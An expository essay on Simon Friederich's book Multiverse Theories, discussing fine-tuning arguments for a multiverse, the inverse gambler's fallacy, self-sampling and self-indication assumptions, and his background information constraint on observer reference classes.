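# Simon Friederich on observer selection and typicality in the multiverse debate

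## The book and the reasoning it examines

Simon Friederich's *Multiverse Theories* (2021) is a philosophical study of the idea that our universe is one of many. A multiverse is a collection of real universes, or of distant regions of a single universe, in which the constants or the laws of nature differ. Nobody can observe the other universes, so any evidence for them has to come from our own, and part of that evidence is the fact that we exist as observers. Much of the book concerns what we may infer from that fact.

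Friederich holds doctorates in physics and in philosophy, and was Associate Professor of Philosophy of Science at the University of Groningen when the book came out. In his preface he says it leaves him "rather cold" whether there are other universes and whether anyone can test theories about them. He admits that this indifference sometimes sapped his motivation, but hopes that it kept him from both enthusiasm and dismissal. Readers may want to treat this with some caution, because his indifference to the multiverse can hardly extend to his own solutions. He himself remarks that academics are worst at judging the views to which they have already committed themselves in public, and parts of the book grew out of papers from 2017 to 2019 in which he had committed himself in this way.

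The book has four parts. In Part I, Friederich explains the physics and considers, without much sympathy, the inference from a life-friendly universe to a divine designer. In Part II, he asks whether life-friendliness supports a multiverse instead. Part III is about testing specific multiverse theories and about puzzles of self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is). In Part IV, he discusses more radical proposals: the branching worlds of the Everett interpretation of quantum theory, David Lewis's doctrine that all possible worlds are real, and Max Tegmark's doctrine that all mathematical structures exist physically. He argues that nobody can coherently believe the last two.

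Friederich concludes that a multiverse is a serious scientific possibility, but that we may never be able to test any specific multiverse theory rigorously.

The first half of the verdict relies heavily on the "landscape" multiverse, which the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes. String theory, a candidate for a unified theory of particles and gravity, seems to allow about 10^500 lowest-energy states, each with its own effective laws and constants. In many models of cosmic inflation, rapid expansion never ends everywhere at once and keeps producing new "island universes" in which those states might occur. Physicists had reasons unrelated to life for pursuing both ideas.

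In *Are We Living in a Multiverse?*, Friederich (2020) sides with the physicist Paul Steinhardt, who derides the multiverse as a "Theory of Anything". A multiverse theory yields predictions only once someone decides how to model and count observers, and Friederich thinks these choices leave room for almost any prediction one likes. *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses* (2025) describes his stance as nuanced but pessimistic, and quotes him calling such predictions "hopelessly unreliable".

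### Fine-tuning and Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning for life is the claim that life could exist only if certain constants and early conditions of the universe lay in very narrow ranges. One example is the strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. According to Friederich's *Fine-Tuning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if this force had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few elements beyond hydrogen, if any. The production of both carbon and oxygen in stars limits the force's strength much more tightly. Some physicists are unconvinced by the fine-tuning claim. Fred Adams, for example, argues that the habitable range of the constants is considerable, and that a somewhat different universe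 might have offered life more opportunities than ours does.

Suppose the claim is right. To work out what it supports, Friederich uses Bayes' rule, which governs how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. For two rival hypotheses H1 and H2, evidence E and background information B, the rule in its odds form is:

P(H1 | E, B) / P(H2 | E, B) = [P(H1 | B) / P(H2 | B)] × [P(E | H1, B) / P(E | H2, B)]

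The left side gives the odds of H1 against H2 after the evidence comes in. The right side multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on H1 than on H2. Someone who first thinks H2 four times as probable as H1, and then learns something twelve times as probable on H1 as on H2, should now favour H1 by three to one.

Much of Friederich's argument depends on what counts as B, the background information. This is whatever one already takes as known when weighing a further piece of evidence. A fact that belongs to B has probability 1 on every hypothesis still in play, so it cannot favour one hypothesis over another through the likelihood ratio. If the same fact counts as E, it may favour one of them very strongly.

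The standard argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse treats the existence of a life-friendly universe as evidence, E. In a large and varied multiverse, some universe is almost bound to suit life, whereas a lone universe would suit life only by luck, so the likelihood ratio favours the multiverse. Critics reply that this commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, the mistake of inferring from one remarkable outcome that there were probably many other trials. Friederich approaches the dispute by comparing the argument with an older one in which our existence belongs to the background knowledge, B.

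### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's reply

The older reasoning relies on an observation selection effect, a bias in what we observe that arises because only some conditions allow observers to exist. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* introduces such biases with the example of a fishing net. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If your net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch gives you no evidence about whether the pond contains any.

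In 1938 the physicist Paul Dirac was struck that two very large numbers are both around 10^40. One is the ratio of the electromagnetic force to the gravitational force between an electron and a proton. The other is the age of the universe in the natural units of atomic physics. Dirac did not believe this was an accident, and he postulated that "any two of the very large dimensionless numbers occurring in Nature" stand in a simple mathematical relation (quoted in Physics Today, 1972). Because the age of the universe keeps growing, the ratio of forces must grow too if the match is to hold at all times. Dirac therefore conjectured that gravity weakens as the universe gets older.

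The astrophysicist Robert Dicke answered in 1961 that the match between the two numbers could be explained even if gravity is constant. Observers like us need a star like the sun and chemical elements that exploding stars produce. Those elements did not exist very early in cosmic history, and sun-like stars will have burned out in the very distant future. In the era between, the age of the universe in atomic units is roughly 10^40. Observers like us will therefore find that the numbers match, whether or not gravity changes over time. Dicke had already written in 1957 that the universe's present age is "not random but conditioned by biological factors", as New World Encyclopedia's *Anthropic principle* reports. In 1974 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter generalized this idea into the weak anthropic principle: we must take into account that our place in the universe is "necessarily privileged",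 since it has to be one where observers can exist.

Friederich (2019) puts the exchange between Dirac and Dicke into Bayesian form in *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*. Suppose, with invented figures, that constant gravity starts out twenty times as probable as Dirac's weakening gravity, and that the match seems a thousand times as probable if Dirac is right. The odds then become fifty to one for Dirac. Dicke objects that this calculation uses the wrong evidence and too little background knowledge. We have found only that the numbers match in our own era, and we already knew that we depend on a sun-like star. Given that knowledge, we should expect a match under either theory, so the likelihood ratio drops to about one and the odds return to twenty to one for constant gravity.

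Dicke removed the coincidence as a reason to doubt that gravity is constant, but he did not prove that it is. The evidence against weakening gravity came from separate observations. He also took the existence of observers for granted and asked what they could expect to see, without explaining why they exist. Carter and the philosopher John Leslie nonetheless call his account an "anthropic explanation", and Leslie discusses it together with the argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse. Friederich thinks this is misleading, because Dicke treats our existence as background information, while proponents of the standard multiverse argument treat it as evidence to which we should respond. One can consistently accept Dicke's reasoning and reject the multiverse argument.

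### The self-sampling assumption

Dicke needed to know only where observers like us could not exist. Multiverse reasoning requires more, because observers may exist in many universes and measure different things there. If a theory implies that almost every value compatible with life is measured by some observer, that alone does not determine which value we should expect to measure.

The usual remedy is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which one should reason as if one were drawn at random from a set of observers, called one's reference class. One should therefore expect to observe what most members of the class observe, which is called typicality. Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, notes that nearly every attempt to use the landscape multiverse to explain the measured cosmological constant, which characterizes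 the energy density of empty space, relies on this idea.

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom tries to make SSA plausible by imagining a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the colour of their own cells. Bostrom thinks each prisoner should be 90% confident that their own cell is blue, and most people he has asked agree.

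He supports the intuition with an argument about betting. Suppose every prisoner can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if their cell is blue. At 90 cents each, they jointly spend 90 dollars and get 90 back. Prisoners who were 95% confident would accept a price of 95 cents and would certainly lose five dollars between them. Prisoners who were only 80% confident would sell such tickets at 80 cents, take in 80 dollars and pay out 90. If they all hold the same degree of belief, 90% is the only one that protects them from a sure collective loss. A weaker argument is that ninety prisoners win if they all bet on blue, whereas about fifty win if they flip coins. As Bostrom points out, a rule telling each prisoner by name which colour to pick would produce a hundred winners, but no prisoner has the information to choose that rule.

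Bostrom requires only that the prisoners have no clue to the colour of their cells. No actual lottery needs to have placed them there, and they might have been there since the beginning of the universe.

### Counting observers

The number of prisoners in the dungeon is fixed. Harder questions arise when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, and Bostrom uses a machine he calls the incubator for these cases. The machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, it creates one man, with a black beard. If the coin lands heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You wake in the dark knowing all this, and when the lights come on you see that your beard is black.

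Under SSA, you should give tails a probability of one half while it is dark. If you then learn that your beard is black, that probability should rise to two thirds, because a black beard was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads, which gives a likelihood ratio of two to one.

Some philosophers and physicists add a second rule, which Bostrom named the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they entail. In the dark you should then already think heads twice as probable as tails, because heads makes two men. Learning that your beard is black returns you to even odds, which may seem right for a fair coin. SIA also appeals to many of its supporters because it exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument, the argument from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought.

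Bostrom nevertheless rejects SIA. His best-known reason is a thought experiment in *Anthropic Bias*, after the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*. Physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. On the first, the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers; on the second, a trillion trillion trillion. Nothing else favours either theory, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times as probable as the first. SIA implies that the philosopher is right, since 10^36 observers outnumber 10^24 by a factor of 10^12. By the same reasoning, SIA makes us certain that the universe is infinite, provided that we initially gave that idea a nonzero probability. Bostrom finds it absurd to settle such a question without empirical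 investigation.

This appeals to what we find believable and does not expose a contradiction in SIA. The physicist Ken Olum, for example, defends SIA. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, considers the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive, but adds that someone who rejects SIA need not prefer hypotheses with few observers. Friederich calls its consequences highly counterintuitive and also objects that SIA does not tell us who belongs in the reference class.

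To apply either rule, you have to decide what counts as an observer. In the dungeon, this choice hardly matters. If ten of the blue cells hold polar bears, you can leave them out of the count whether or not bears are observers, because you know that you are not a bear. Your confidence that you are in a blue cell becomes 80 out of 90. In the incubator, the choice can change your answer. Suppose that heads would have put a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man. Under SSA, when you find yourself in the first room, you should now give heads a probability of one half, instead of the one third you gave it with the second man. Your belief about the coin therefore depends on whether the thing next door would have counted as an observer, even though you know that you are not it. Under SIA, this difference disappears once the lights are on, but not in the dark, where heads gets two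 thirds if a man would occupy the second room and one half if a rock would.

Rocks are an easy case, but Bostrom lists harder ones, such as gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who know nothing of the experiment, and superintelligent computers. He does not claim that his thought experiments settle these cases. Friederich proposes to admit exactly those observers one could be, given what one already knows, and calls this the background information constraint.

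## Does a life-friendly universe point to other universes?

The standard argument for a multiverse takes as its evidence the fact (R) that at least one universe has the right conditions for life. Let M be the hypothesis that there are many universes with different constants, U the hypothesis that there is only one, and B our background knowledge. P(R | M, B) is close to 1, whereas P(R | U, B) is tiny if life needs finely tuned constants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone universe has a one-in-a-million chance of having the right conditions for life, and that you initially consider U a hundred times as probable as M. Learning R should then move you to odds of about ten thousand to one for M.

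Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justify a figure like one in a million, since we have no independent reason to prefer any particular probability distribution over the constants' possible values. Most of the dispute, however, is about what follows if the probability is tiny.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who sees someone roll a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. The gambler is wrong, because this roll had a one in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first or the thousandth. Hacking attributed this mistake only to multiverse arguments that infer a long series of universes, one after another. In 2000 the philosopher Roger White extended the charge to arguments for every kind of multiverse.

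White objects that R leaves out part of what we know. We know that this universe, which he calls α, suits life, not just that some universe does. Suppose each big bang is like the roll of an n-sided die, with only one side producing a universe that permits life. The chance that α would permit life is then 1/n, however many other universes there are. The likelihood ratio on this evidence is therefore one, so the odds don't change.

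To show why we may not use the weaker fact R instead, White imagines that he feels sick and that someone suggests Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking makes it more probable that someone in the room feels sick, but not that White does, and White knows that he is the one who is sick. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, accept this part of White's case but reject his conclusion about the multiverse.

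### Two urns

Defenders of the standard argument reply that White overlooks an observation selection effect, namely that nobody could have observed a universe hostile to life. The philosopher Darren Bradley illustrates this with an urn that holds one or two balls, depending on a fair coin toss. Further tosses determine whether each ball is small or large. The urn has a hole that only a small ball fits through, and a small ball comes out if there is one inside.

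A small ball comes out. The probability of this was 1/2 if the urn held one ball and 3/4 if it held two, because only two large balls would have prevented it. The likelihood ratio is three to two, so your confidence that there were two balls should rise from 1/2 to 3/5. The effect is larger when small balls are rare and the rival hypothesis posits many balls. If one ball in a thousand is small, you are about 632 times as likely to get a small ball from an urn of a thousand balls as from an urn of one. Small balls stand for life-friendly universes, and Bradley concludes that the fact that we find ourselves in one supports a multiverse.

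Klaas Landsman, who thinks the multiverse argument is fallacious, changes the set-up. The coin toss now determines whether there is one urn or two, each with a single ball, and you can draw only from one particular urn. Again, only a small ball fits through the hole, and you draw one. The probability of this was 1/2 whether or not there was a second urn, so your confidence that there are two urns stays at 1/2.

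Both calculations are correct, and both include a hole that lets only small balls through, so the selection effect cannot settle the dispute by itself. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, traces the difference to whether we may reason as if we could have lived in another universe. In Bradley's urn, any small ball might have been the one you drew, just as any life-friendly universe might have been ours. In Landsman's version, you can draw from only one particular urn, as if we could have existed only in this universe or not at all.

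White thinks that reasoning as if we could have lived in another universe would make sense only if something bizarre were true, such as our having once been disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe. Bradley and others see no good reason to rule out such reasoning. Bradley also argues that even if we could have existed only in this universe, it is more likely to exist the more universes there are. White can reply that he was asking why this universe suits life, not why it exists.

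### The fine-tuned planet and the fine-tuned ancestors

Friederich hoped to make progress with real cases that resemble the cosmic one more closely than urns do. The first is Earth, where life could not have evolved if the planet's size, its distance from the sun or its supply of certain elements had been significantly different. Few people find this mysterious, because there are enormous numbers of planets, a few of them are bound to suit life, and we had to find ourselves on one of those.

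This looks like the multiverse argument on a smaller scale, and it seems sound. But a critic could object, as White does about α, that the existence of other planets does not make this planet any more likely to suit life, so Earth's suitability may simply be luck. We can ignore this critic because astronomers have observed other planets. Whether we appeal to a selection effect or to luck, we can agree that most planets are hostile and that it would be pointless to look for a law or a designer that made Earth habitable. Astronomers with no evidence of any planet but their own would have to decide whether its suitability for life is a reason to believe in others. They would face the same dispute that we face about universes.

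The second case concerns our ancestors over the last 500 million years. Every one of them survived to reproductive age and had offspring that did the same. Natural selection explains why organisms in general are well adapted, but it does not fully explain why this particular line never died out. We can add that we picked these animals out because they were our ancestors, and an animal without offspring could not be anyone's ancestor. Or we can say that they, and we, were lucky. Biologists don't need to choose between these responses, because they know independently that our ancestors had many siblings and cousins that died young or left no descendants.

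So neither case shows what to infer when the fine-tuning is our only evidence. Friederich suggests that the problem of the constants may be too different from any problem with an agreed solution, and that established standards of rationality may not determine whether the multiverse argument is fallacious. Friederich (2021) reaches the same conclusion about those standards in the book's chapter on the subject, *The Standard Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*. His cases only partly support this. They show that a certain kind of analogy does not help, but a general theory of evidence still might.

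### Old evidence and double-counting

Even if the fallacy charge fails, a further difficulty is that everyone who has wondered about multiverses already knew that the universe permits life (R). R is therefore old evidence and cannot change any odds.

A common remedy is to imagine someone who knows as much as possible of what we know, except for R, and to ask how learning R would affect that person's beliefs. This person would have to be unaware of their own existence, so it is hard to say what prior probabilities they ought to have. But these priors matter a great deal. For example, the hypothesis that a powerful creator was determined to make a universe exactly like ours predicts everything we observe with certainty, yet hardly anyone believes it, because its prior probability is minuscule. A multiverse hypothesis might have the same problem unless something besides fine-tuning supports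 it.

The philosopher Cory Juhl doubts that we can find evidence for a multiverse theory that is independent of the fact that our universe's constants suit life. Any data in favour of such a theory will come from our own universe and will probably imply that fact. If we use the data to justify a respectable prior probability for the theory, and then add the life-friendly constants as further support, we count the same fact twice. Juhl compares this to a prosecutor who cites fingerprints on the murder weapon as grounds for suspecting someone, and then cites them again as proof of guilt.

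Friederich (2019), in *Fine-Tuning as old evidence, double-counting, and the multiverse*, considers the warning useful but thinks we can in principle avoid the mistake. To do so, we need to set the prior using only the part of the data that does not follow from R. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, show how this might work. Certain details of its fluctuations support cosmic inflation, which in turn suggests a multiverse. Those details do not follow from the mere fact that the universe permits life, since otherwise physicists could have predicted them without the theory of inflation.

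This reply shows that a multiverse theory could have independent support, but the landscape multiverse has rather little of it. String theory lacks direct empirical support, and no one has rigorously established that the landscape contains a universe with exactly our laws and constants.

### Friederich's new argument

The old-evidence problem arises because the standard argument uses the fact that life exists as its evidence. Physicists were surprised instead by how precisely the constants have to match the needs of life, which Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, identifies as the discovery behind these arguments. Friederich bases his own argument on that discovery and, like Dicke, treats the existence of life as background information.

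He compares a multiverse theory, T_M, with a single-universe theory, T_U, according to which some constant has exactly the value that we measure, λ0. The background information B includes the fact that our universe permits life, but leaves the value of the constant open. Since T_U makes the measured value certain, the odds after the measurement are:

P(T_M | λ0, B) / P(T_U | λ0, B) = [P(T_M | B) / P(T_U | B)] × P(λ0 | T_M, B)

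The last factor shows the usual weakness of multiverse theories, which is that measuring one value gives little support to a theory that allows many. Suppose T_M starts out ten times as probable as T_U, perhaps because it is more elegant and has fewer unexplained constants. Suppose it also allows 1,000 equally likely values. Measuring λ0 then multiplies the odds of T_M against T_U by 1/1,000, which lowers them to 1 to 100.

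Physicists now discover that only 10 of the 1,000 values permit observers. We already knew that our universe has observers, so on T_M we should have expected one of those 10 values, and λ0 had a probability of 1/10. The odds become 10 × 1/10, which is even. The fine-tuning has raised the odds of the multiverse relative to its rival by a factor of 100, but this need not make it the more probable theory. If the two theories had started with even odds, T_M would still be ten times less probable than its rival.

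This calculation does not depend on whether we could have lived in another universe, because we ask only which value our universe has, given that it permits life. Friederich therefore thinks the argument does not commit the inverse gambler's fallacy. The argument also does not require us to imagine a person who does not know that they exist.

The key premise is that the discovery of fine-tuning leaves the prior odds, P(T_M | B) / P(T_U | B), roughly unchanged. Friederich finds this plausible because the physical and chemical requirements of life seem unrelated to the theoretical virtues we based those odds on. But B includes the fact that our universe permits life, and fine-tuning affects how well each theory fits that fact. T_U guarantees a life-friendly value, but White would say that on T_M this universe had only 10 chances in 1,000 of getting one. If the priors must reflect this, the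 discovery shifts them from 10 to 1 for the multiverse to 10 to 1 against it. The measurement then brings the odds to 100 to 1 against, the same as before anyone knew about fine-tuning. Bradley could reply that in a large multiverse we were almost certain to find ourselves with a life-friendly value, so the priors can stay as they are. So their old disagreement may return in the priors, even though life-friendliness no longer counts as evidence.

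In a 2021 reply, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf also objects to the treatment of the priors. He agrees that the new argument avoids the inverse gambler's fallacy, but argues that it depends on an unjustified premise about the prior probabilities of the competing hypotheses, and that plausible replacements for this premise leave other steps unjustified. He advises defenders of the multiverse to return to the claim that at least one universe permits life, which White thinks we are not entitled to use as evidence on its own.

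### What theories of self-locating belief imply

Isaacs and colleagues think that both sides have relied too heavily on analogies. They also find a gap in White's argument. Suppose the universes have labels on the outside, and Roger lives in Universe One but cannot see its label. The chance that Universe One has life is 1/n regardless of how many universes there are. But Roger does not know that his universe is Universe One, so he cannot assume that the probability that *his* universe has life is also 1/n. He needs a theory of self-locating belief to find that probability.

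They apply three such theories to a small model with either one universe, which has a prior probability of 2/3, or four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours and contains at most one person. You find yourself in a black room. Every room is occupied in the version without fine-tuning, while each room has only a one in ten chance of being occupied in the version with fine-tuning. The table gives the factor by which your observation multiplies the odds on four universes.

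| Theory | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | about 2.7 | about 3.8 |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling | 1 | about 3.4 |

Under compartmentalized conditionalization, you reason as if you had learned only that *someone* is in a black room. Under self-indication, the factor is 4 in both versions, because you should expect four universes to contain four times as many people in your situation as one universe, whether inhabited universes are common or rare. White was therefore right that self-indication gives fine-tuning no special role.

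Under self-sampling, the expected proportion of observers in black rooms is a quarter on both hypotheses, so it favors neither. But you also have to rule out worlds without any observers. With fine-tuning, the chance that at least one of four universes has an occupant is about 34%, which is about 3.4 times the 10% chance for a single universe.

All three theories have unwelcome consequences in other cases. Under the first, reading almost any long book can be overwhelming evidence for a multiverse, because somebody is much more likely to read exactly those words if there are a vast number of universes. Isaacs and colleagues concede that every precise theory they know faces serious objections, so they prove two general results that also cover theories nobody has yet proposed.

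The first result applies when a universe has a small probability p of containing observers. Under certain assumptions, our evidence must then favour n universes over one for every n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. If p is one in a thousand, this covers every multiverse with fewer than a thousand universes. The case of two universes shows why. The probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 2p(1 − p) if there are two and p if there is one, so it is higher with two whenever p is below 1/2. And if exactly one universe is inhabited, its inhabitants cannot tell from what they see whether there is an empty one as well.

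The second result covers multiverses of any finite size, but requires the further assumption that our evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe had observers. Both proofs also assume that the universes are independent and equally likely to have any given character, and that our evidence depends only on what our own universe is like. The authors call these assumptions idealizations, and the universes that physicists discuss are not entirely independent. But White's own dice are independent too, so he cannot easily object to the results on that ground. The results appeared after Friederich's book, and they give some reason to doubt his suggestion that the question has no answer.

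### Eternal inflation and the fallacy charge

Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at how physicists think universes form. He replies to philosophers who suspect that a universe has its constants essentially, so one with different constants would not have been ours. If they are right, our universe, α, could not have existed without suiting life, so we should not compare it to a die that might have landed differently. More universes would then make it more probable that α exists.

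Many physicists favour a theory that combines eternal inflation with string theory. According to this theory, our universe began as a region of space that stopped inflating, and random processes fixed its constants. Goff argues that we should identify our universe by that region, as we might identify a person by the sperm and egg they came from. Like one of White's dice, the same region could then have turned out differently, with constants hostile to life, and what happened in other regions had no effect on its chances.

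Goff supports this with the case of Jane, who learns that the doctor responsible for her conception by IVF rolled two dice and fertilized the egg only because they showed a double six. She would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors must have rolled dice over other eggs. She could reasonably suspect that her own doctor had rolled several times, but that would correspond to our universe having had several attempts at its constants, which is not what multiverse theorists propose. The example avoids a weakness of Landsman's urn, since Jane, like us, did not exist before the lucky outcome. But it assumes that she could have come only from that egg. Isaacs and colleagues agree with White and Goff that our evidence concerns our own universe, but they deny that our universe's chance of suiting life settles how probable we should have thought it that *our* universe would suit life. Goff's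 argument from inflation is about that chance, so it does not address their point.

The philosopher Kenny Boyce doubts that the fallacy charge depends on such questions of identity. In *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, he includes the existence of α in the background information. If α has its constants essentially, then it was certain to suit life whether or not there are other universes, so its suitability is not evidence for or against them. Supposing that we could have lived in another universe does not help the case for a multiverse either. Boyce compares possible people to marbles in a bag, and each inhabited universe to a draw. The probability that a given marble comes out on a given draw does not depend on how many other draws take place. If he is right, Friederich was mistaken to think that the dispute depends on whether we could have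 lived elsewhere. Boyce admits, however, that the probabilities he uses may not be the ones that should guide our own beliefs about a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues are interested in the ones that should.

Critics have continued to object since then. Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe. Boyce (2025) returned to the analogies in which a selection effect makes one improbable event evidence of many trials in *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, presented at the Miami Physics Conference in December 2025.

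## Who counts as an observer? The Jovians and the cosmological constant

To test a multiverse theory, physicists have to decide which observers we should compare ourselves with. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) used an example from our solar system to show how much can depend on this choice. Suppose one theory of how life develops implies that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and a rival theory implies that they don't. If the first theory is right, Jovians far outnumber humans, because Jupiter is much larger than Earth.

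Suppose there are 8 billion humans and, if the Jovian theory is true, 792 billion Jovians. Under SSA, with both groups in the reference class, your chance of being human is 1 in 100 if the Jovians exist and 100% if they don't. Finding that you are human therefore divides the odds of the Jovian theory by 100. If the two theories were equally probable on biological grounds, you should now be about 99% confident that Jupiter is uninhabited, even without any observations of the planet.

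Hartle and Srednicki consider this absurd. They accept that the factor of 1/100 would be right if someone had picked one intelligent being at random from the solar system and told us the result, but nobody has done so. Anyone who calculates as if this had happened commits what they call the "selection fallacy". They think the number of Jovians is irrelevant until we have data about them. They also recall Christiaan Huygens, who assumed in 1698 that Earth was a typical planet and inferred that the other planets must have something that serves as water.

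The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin replies in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) that assuming we are typical is a winning betting strategy, much as Bostrom argued for his prisoners. But each prisoner knows that the others exist, whereas the dispute here is about whether the Jovians exist.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, deal with the Jovians by adopting SIA for the sake of argument. Your existence then favours the Jovian theory by a factor of 100, and the discovery that you are human cancels this exactly. Friederich is unwilling to pay that price, since SIA also vindicates the presumptuous philosopher. (At one point his paper has the inequality between the two populations the wrong way round, with far fewer Jovians than humans. His later calculation has it right.)

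### Can we test whether we are typical?

Two years after introducing the Jovians, Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, proposed to test assumptions about typicality along with physical theories. In a large enough universe, everything we know about ourselves and our surroundings probably recurs in many places. We may be able to work out from a physical theory T how many such places there are, but not which one is ours. To predict what *we* will see, we have to add a probability distribution over the places, which they call a xerographic distribution, ξ. If we consider ourselves typical, we give each of N places a probability of 1/N, but we may also choose an uneven distribution or a different class of observers. Observations then test the pair (T, ξ), which they call a framework. Srednicki and Hartle give each framework a prior probability and update it by Bayes'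 rule.

They illustrate this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles, all with observers. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only ten are. We see red. If we assume that we are typical of all observers, seeing red favours the all-red theory by ten to one. If we assume only that we are typical of observers who see red, it favours neither theory, because such observers see red on either theory.

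We can also hold the theory fixed and compare the two assumptions. Given that only ten cycles are red, the assumption that we are typical of all observers gave our observation a probability of 1/10, and the narrower assumption made it certain. Our observation therefore favors the narrower assumption by a factor of ten. But this is only because that assumption already includes what we observed, and Srednicki and Hartle themselves call its success trivial. They care more about whether a framework predicts new data.

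Friederich thinks that nobody can test typicality. If a coin has an unknown bias, one hypothesis about the bias is true, and tossing the coin gives us evidence about which one. But no xerographic distribution is the true one, except in the trivial sense that each observer is one particular observer. He returns to the dungeon with 90 blue cells and ten red ones. A prisoner who gives each cell a probability of 1/100 of being hers learns that her cell is blue. As Friederich reads the proposal, she should now ask how well this evidence supports the even distribution over all hundred cells. That distribution retains some probability, because it allowed for a blue cell. But it still implies a one in ten chance that her cell is red, although she knows it is blue.

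Friederich says she should instead update the distribution, which gives each blue cell a probability of (1/100) / (9/10) = 1/90 and each red cell a probability of zero. He calls Srednicki and Hartle's proposal incoherent in *Testing Multiverse Theories* (2021), the book's first chapter on the subject.

That seems too harsh, because the prisoner could do both. Suppose she can't decide between an even distribution over all the cells and an even distribution over the blue ones, and gives each a weight of one half. When she learns that her cell is blue, she can narrow the first distribution to the blue cells and also raise the weight of the second to about 53%. Each blue cell then has a probability of 1/90. She would get the same result by averaging the two distributions and then updating the average, which is what Friederich recommends to people who can't decide. So the scheme needn't lead to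 a contradiction. His better point is that the change from 50% to 53% doesn't seem to be a change in belief about anything, since no fact about the dungeon would make either distribution correct.

### The background information constraint

Under Friederich's own rule, the background information constraint (BIC), your reference class contains exactly those observers you could be, given your background information. For the prisoner, these are at first all hundred prisoners, and later the 90 in blue cells. BIC also has a neutrality condition, which says that you should treat the members of the class as equally probable only if your information gives you no reason to favor one over another. A prisoner who smells fresh red paint could still be in any cell, but she should give each red cell more weight than each blue one.

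Garriga and Vilenkin had proposed a similar rule. Their ideal reference class consists of all observers who have exactly the same information as you. An eternally inflating multiverse contains infinitely many of them. When they all make the same measurement, the probability of a result is the fraction of the class that gets it.

Friederich finds this too restrictive. The hundred prisoners presumably have different memories, so each would be the only member of her class, but that is no reason for them to stop being 90% confident that their cells are blue. BIC avoids the problem, because a prisoner's memories give her no information about which cell she is in. The two rules may differ little in practice. Garriga and Vilenkin also allow wider classes that leave out irrelevant information, and they advise us to consider ourselves typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the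 contrary.

Their paper has a good example of why it matters who you could be. Suppose half of all civilizations have nine million members and half have one million. Nobody knows which kind they live in, but each civilization has one astronomer who is about to find out. The astronomers should think both results equally likely, since large civilizations have no more astronomers than small ones. Ordinary citizens should be 90% confident that theirs is large. BIC supports both answers, because an astronomer knows that she isn't an ordinary citizen.

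However, the phrase "could be" is unclear. A prisoner who remembers her name knows which person she is but not which cell she is in. BIC therefore gives the expected answer only if we describe the prisoners by their cells rather than their names.

For the Jovians, the result depends on how much we take as known. We know that we are human, and even know our names and dates of birth, so on our full information each of us could be only one person. This excludes the Jovians from the reference class, so the factor of 1/100 disappears and the odds remain what they were on biological grounds alone. Hartle and Srednicki reach the same conclusion, but BIC lets us keep random sampling for cases like the dungeon.

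One might object that we should set aside the fact that we are human, since we want to know what that fact is evidence for. We could then be Jovians, and the factor of 1/100 would apply again. But it has to multiply some prior odds, and Friederich points out that we no longer know what these should be. It is unclear whether someone who might be a Jovian would know the results from human particle accelerators, or how probable they should think it that Jupiter is inhabited. Our ordinary sense of what is plausible relies on far more knowledge than such a person would have. Friederich concludes that there is no robust case against the existence of Jovians.

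This doesn't show that the penalty is a mistake. If you consider both theories equally probable on your full information and want the two calculations to agree, you must have favoured the Jovian theory by 100 to 1 before learning that you were human, which is the ratio SIA gives. Friederich rejects SIA but offers no other rule for such priors, so he leaves the question open for anyone who reasons from the smaller body of information.

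### Explaining a value we already know

We can avoid these difficulties with the Jovians by using everything we know, but physicists who want to explain the cosmological constant can't do the same. A large positive constant would have made the universe expand too fast for matter to clump into galaxies, and a large negative one would have made it collapse before life could evolve. Steven Weinberg argued in 1987 that observers can therefore find only a limited range of values. The landscape multiverse contains universes with every value in this range. If our background information includes the value we measured, we could only be observers who measure that value, and any theory on which such observers exist will "predict" it trivially. To test whether a theory accounts for the value, we have to leave it out of our background information.

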